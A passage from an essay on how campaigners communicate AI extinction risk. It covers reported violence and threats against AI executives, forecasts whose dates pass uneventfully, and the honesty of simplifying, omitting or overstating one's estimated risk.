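The violence is better documented. Early on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco, then threatened to burn down OpenAI's offices. Thubron reports in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* that police found a document on him that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and had a section about "our impending extinction". Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty.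 New details about his mental health emerged when he appeared in court in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Two days after the attack, someone in a passing car apparently fired a shot at the same house, and police arrested two people. International Business Times UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed a link between the incidents, and that violence tied directly to opposition to AI remains rare.

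Threats have become more common. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a surge of violent rhetoric and several police responses to threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It links the surge to opposition to AI in general. One man who allegedly threatened employees' children accused Anthropic of theft, not of endangering humanity. Fear of extinction seems to have played a part in one serious attack, but how much it contributes to the wider hostility is unknown.

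One attack can't show that publicity makes violence more likely, and a person in crisis may fixate on whatever danger is in the news. But those who spread the argument should worry that some listeners, told that a few named people are about to kill everyone, would conclude that almost anything is justified to stop them. Speakers can avoid encouraging this by talking about laws and companies instead of villains, suggesting lawful ways to act, and admitting how uncertain the forecast is. Altman himself wrote after the attack that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", while asking people not to act on it violently.

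### When predicted dates pass

Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and *AI 2027* has a year in its title. If those years pass uneventfully, people may stop listening. Something like this happened to environmentalists. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famine on that scale did not happen, and critics of environmental warnings have cited the book ever since.

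A failed forecast does not always discredit later warnings. In 1993 Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence could be created within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, the year warnings about AI reached the front pages, and hardly anyone seems to have held the failed forecast against those warnings. But Vinge had made his forecast to a far smaller audience than Coxon's.

Careful forecasters can be judged wrong when the disaster they warn about does not happen. Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. If the true figure is 15 percent, people will most likely still be alive in 2036, and many will say he was wrong, although he had told them that survival was more likely. A warning that helps prevent a disaster can also look mistaken. Programmers spent years repairing software before the year 2000, and because so little went wrong, many people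 remember the "millennium bug" as a false alarm.

Communicators can reduce the damage by giving a range of dates, by repeating that "could" does not mean "will", and by saying in advance what would make them less worried. They will sound less urgent, but they will have an answer in 2031 if no catastrophe has happened by then.

### Is it honest?

Suppose a campaigner fears extinction most but opens with chatbots and children because the message test suggests that more people will listen. If she also cares about children, and tells anyone who asks what worries her most, she is choosing which topic to raise first, as every speaker does. She deceives people if she collects their signatures for safer chatbots and then presents those signatures to a legislator as support for halting AI development. One check is whether her listeners would feel tricked if they learned her main concern the next day.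 Techdirt made this kind of complaint about effective altruism, saying that the movement had attracted people with one cause and then turned to another.

Campaigners also have a practical reason to be open. They hope that laws on nearer harms will later help to control more dangerous systems. If voters and legislators learn of this plan only afterwards, opponents can portray even a sensible safety law as a trick.

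Simplifying is unavoidable, and most omissions are harmless. An omission misleads when the missing fact would change what a reasonable listener concludes. For example, it is misleading to quote Amodei's 10 to 25 percent as the chance of extinction, or to cite the signatures on the 2023 pause letter as proof that experts feared extinction, though a speaker could correct either claim by adding one sentence.

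Exaggerating one's own certainty is harder to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares believe what the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims, so it is honest even if they are mistaken. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent would be lying if they used the same title. They might answer that reducing even a 5 percent chance of extinction justifies a lie. But if extinction is bad enough to excuse lying at 5 percent, it seems to excuse lying at 0.1 percent too, and anyone who predicted something terrible enough could use the same excuse. Richards and colleagues object to similar reasoning about priorities, in which an outcome treated as infinitely bad outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is.

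Lying about the risk would also remove a safeguard against the speaker's own mistakes. Suppose she gives extinction a 5 percent chance but claims to be certain of it. Her listeners can then only choose whether to believe her. If she gave her real estimate and explained it, they could find a weak step in her reasoning or decide that 5 percent is not enough to justify a pause.

Understatement can mislead in the same way. A researcher who privately gives extinction a 10 percent chance, but speaks in public only about biased software to avoid seeming alarmist, leaves people with a false idea of what he thinks.
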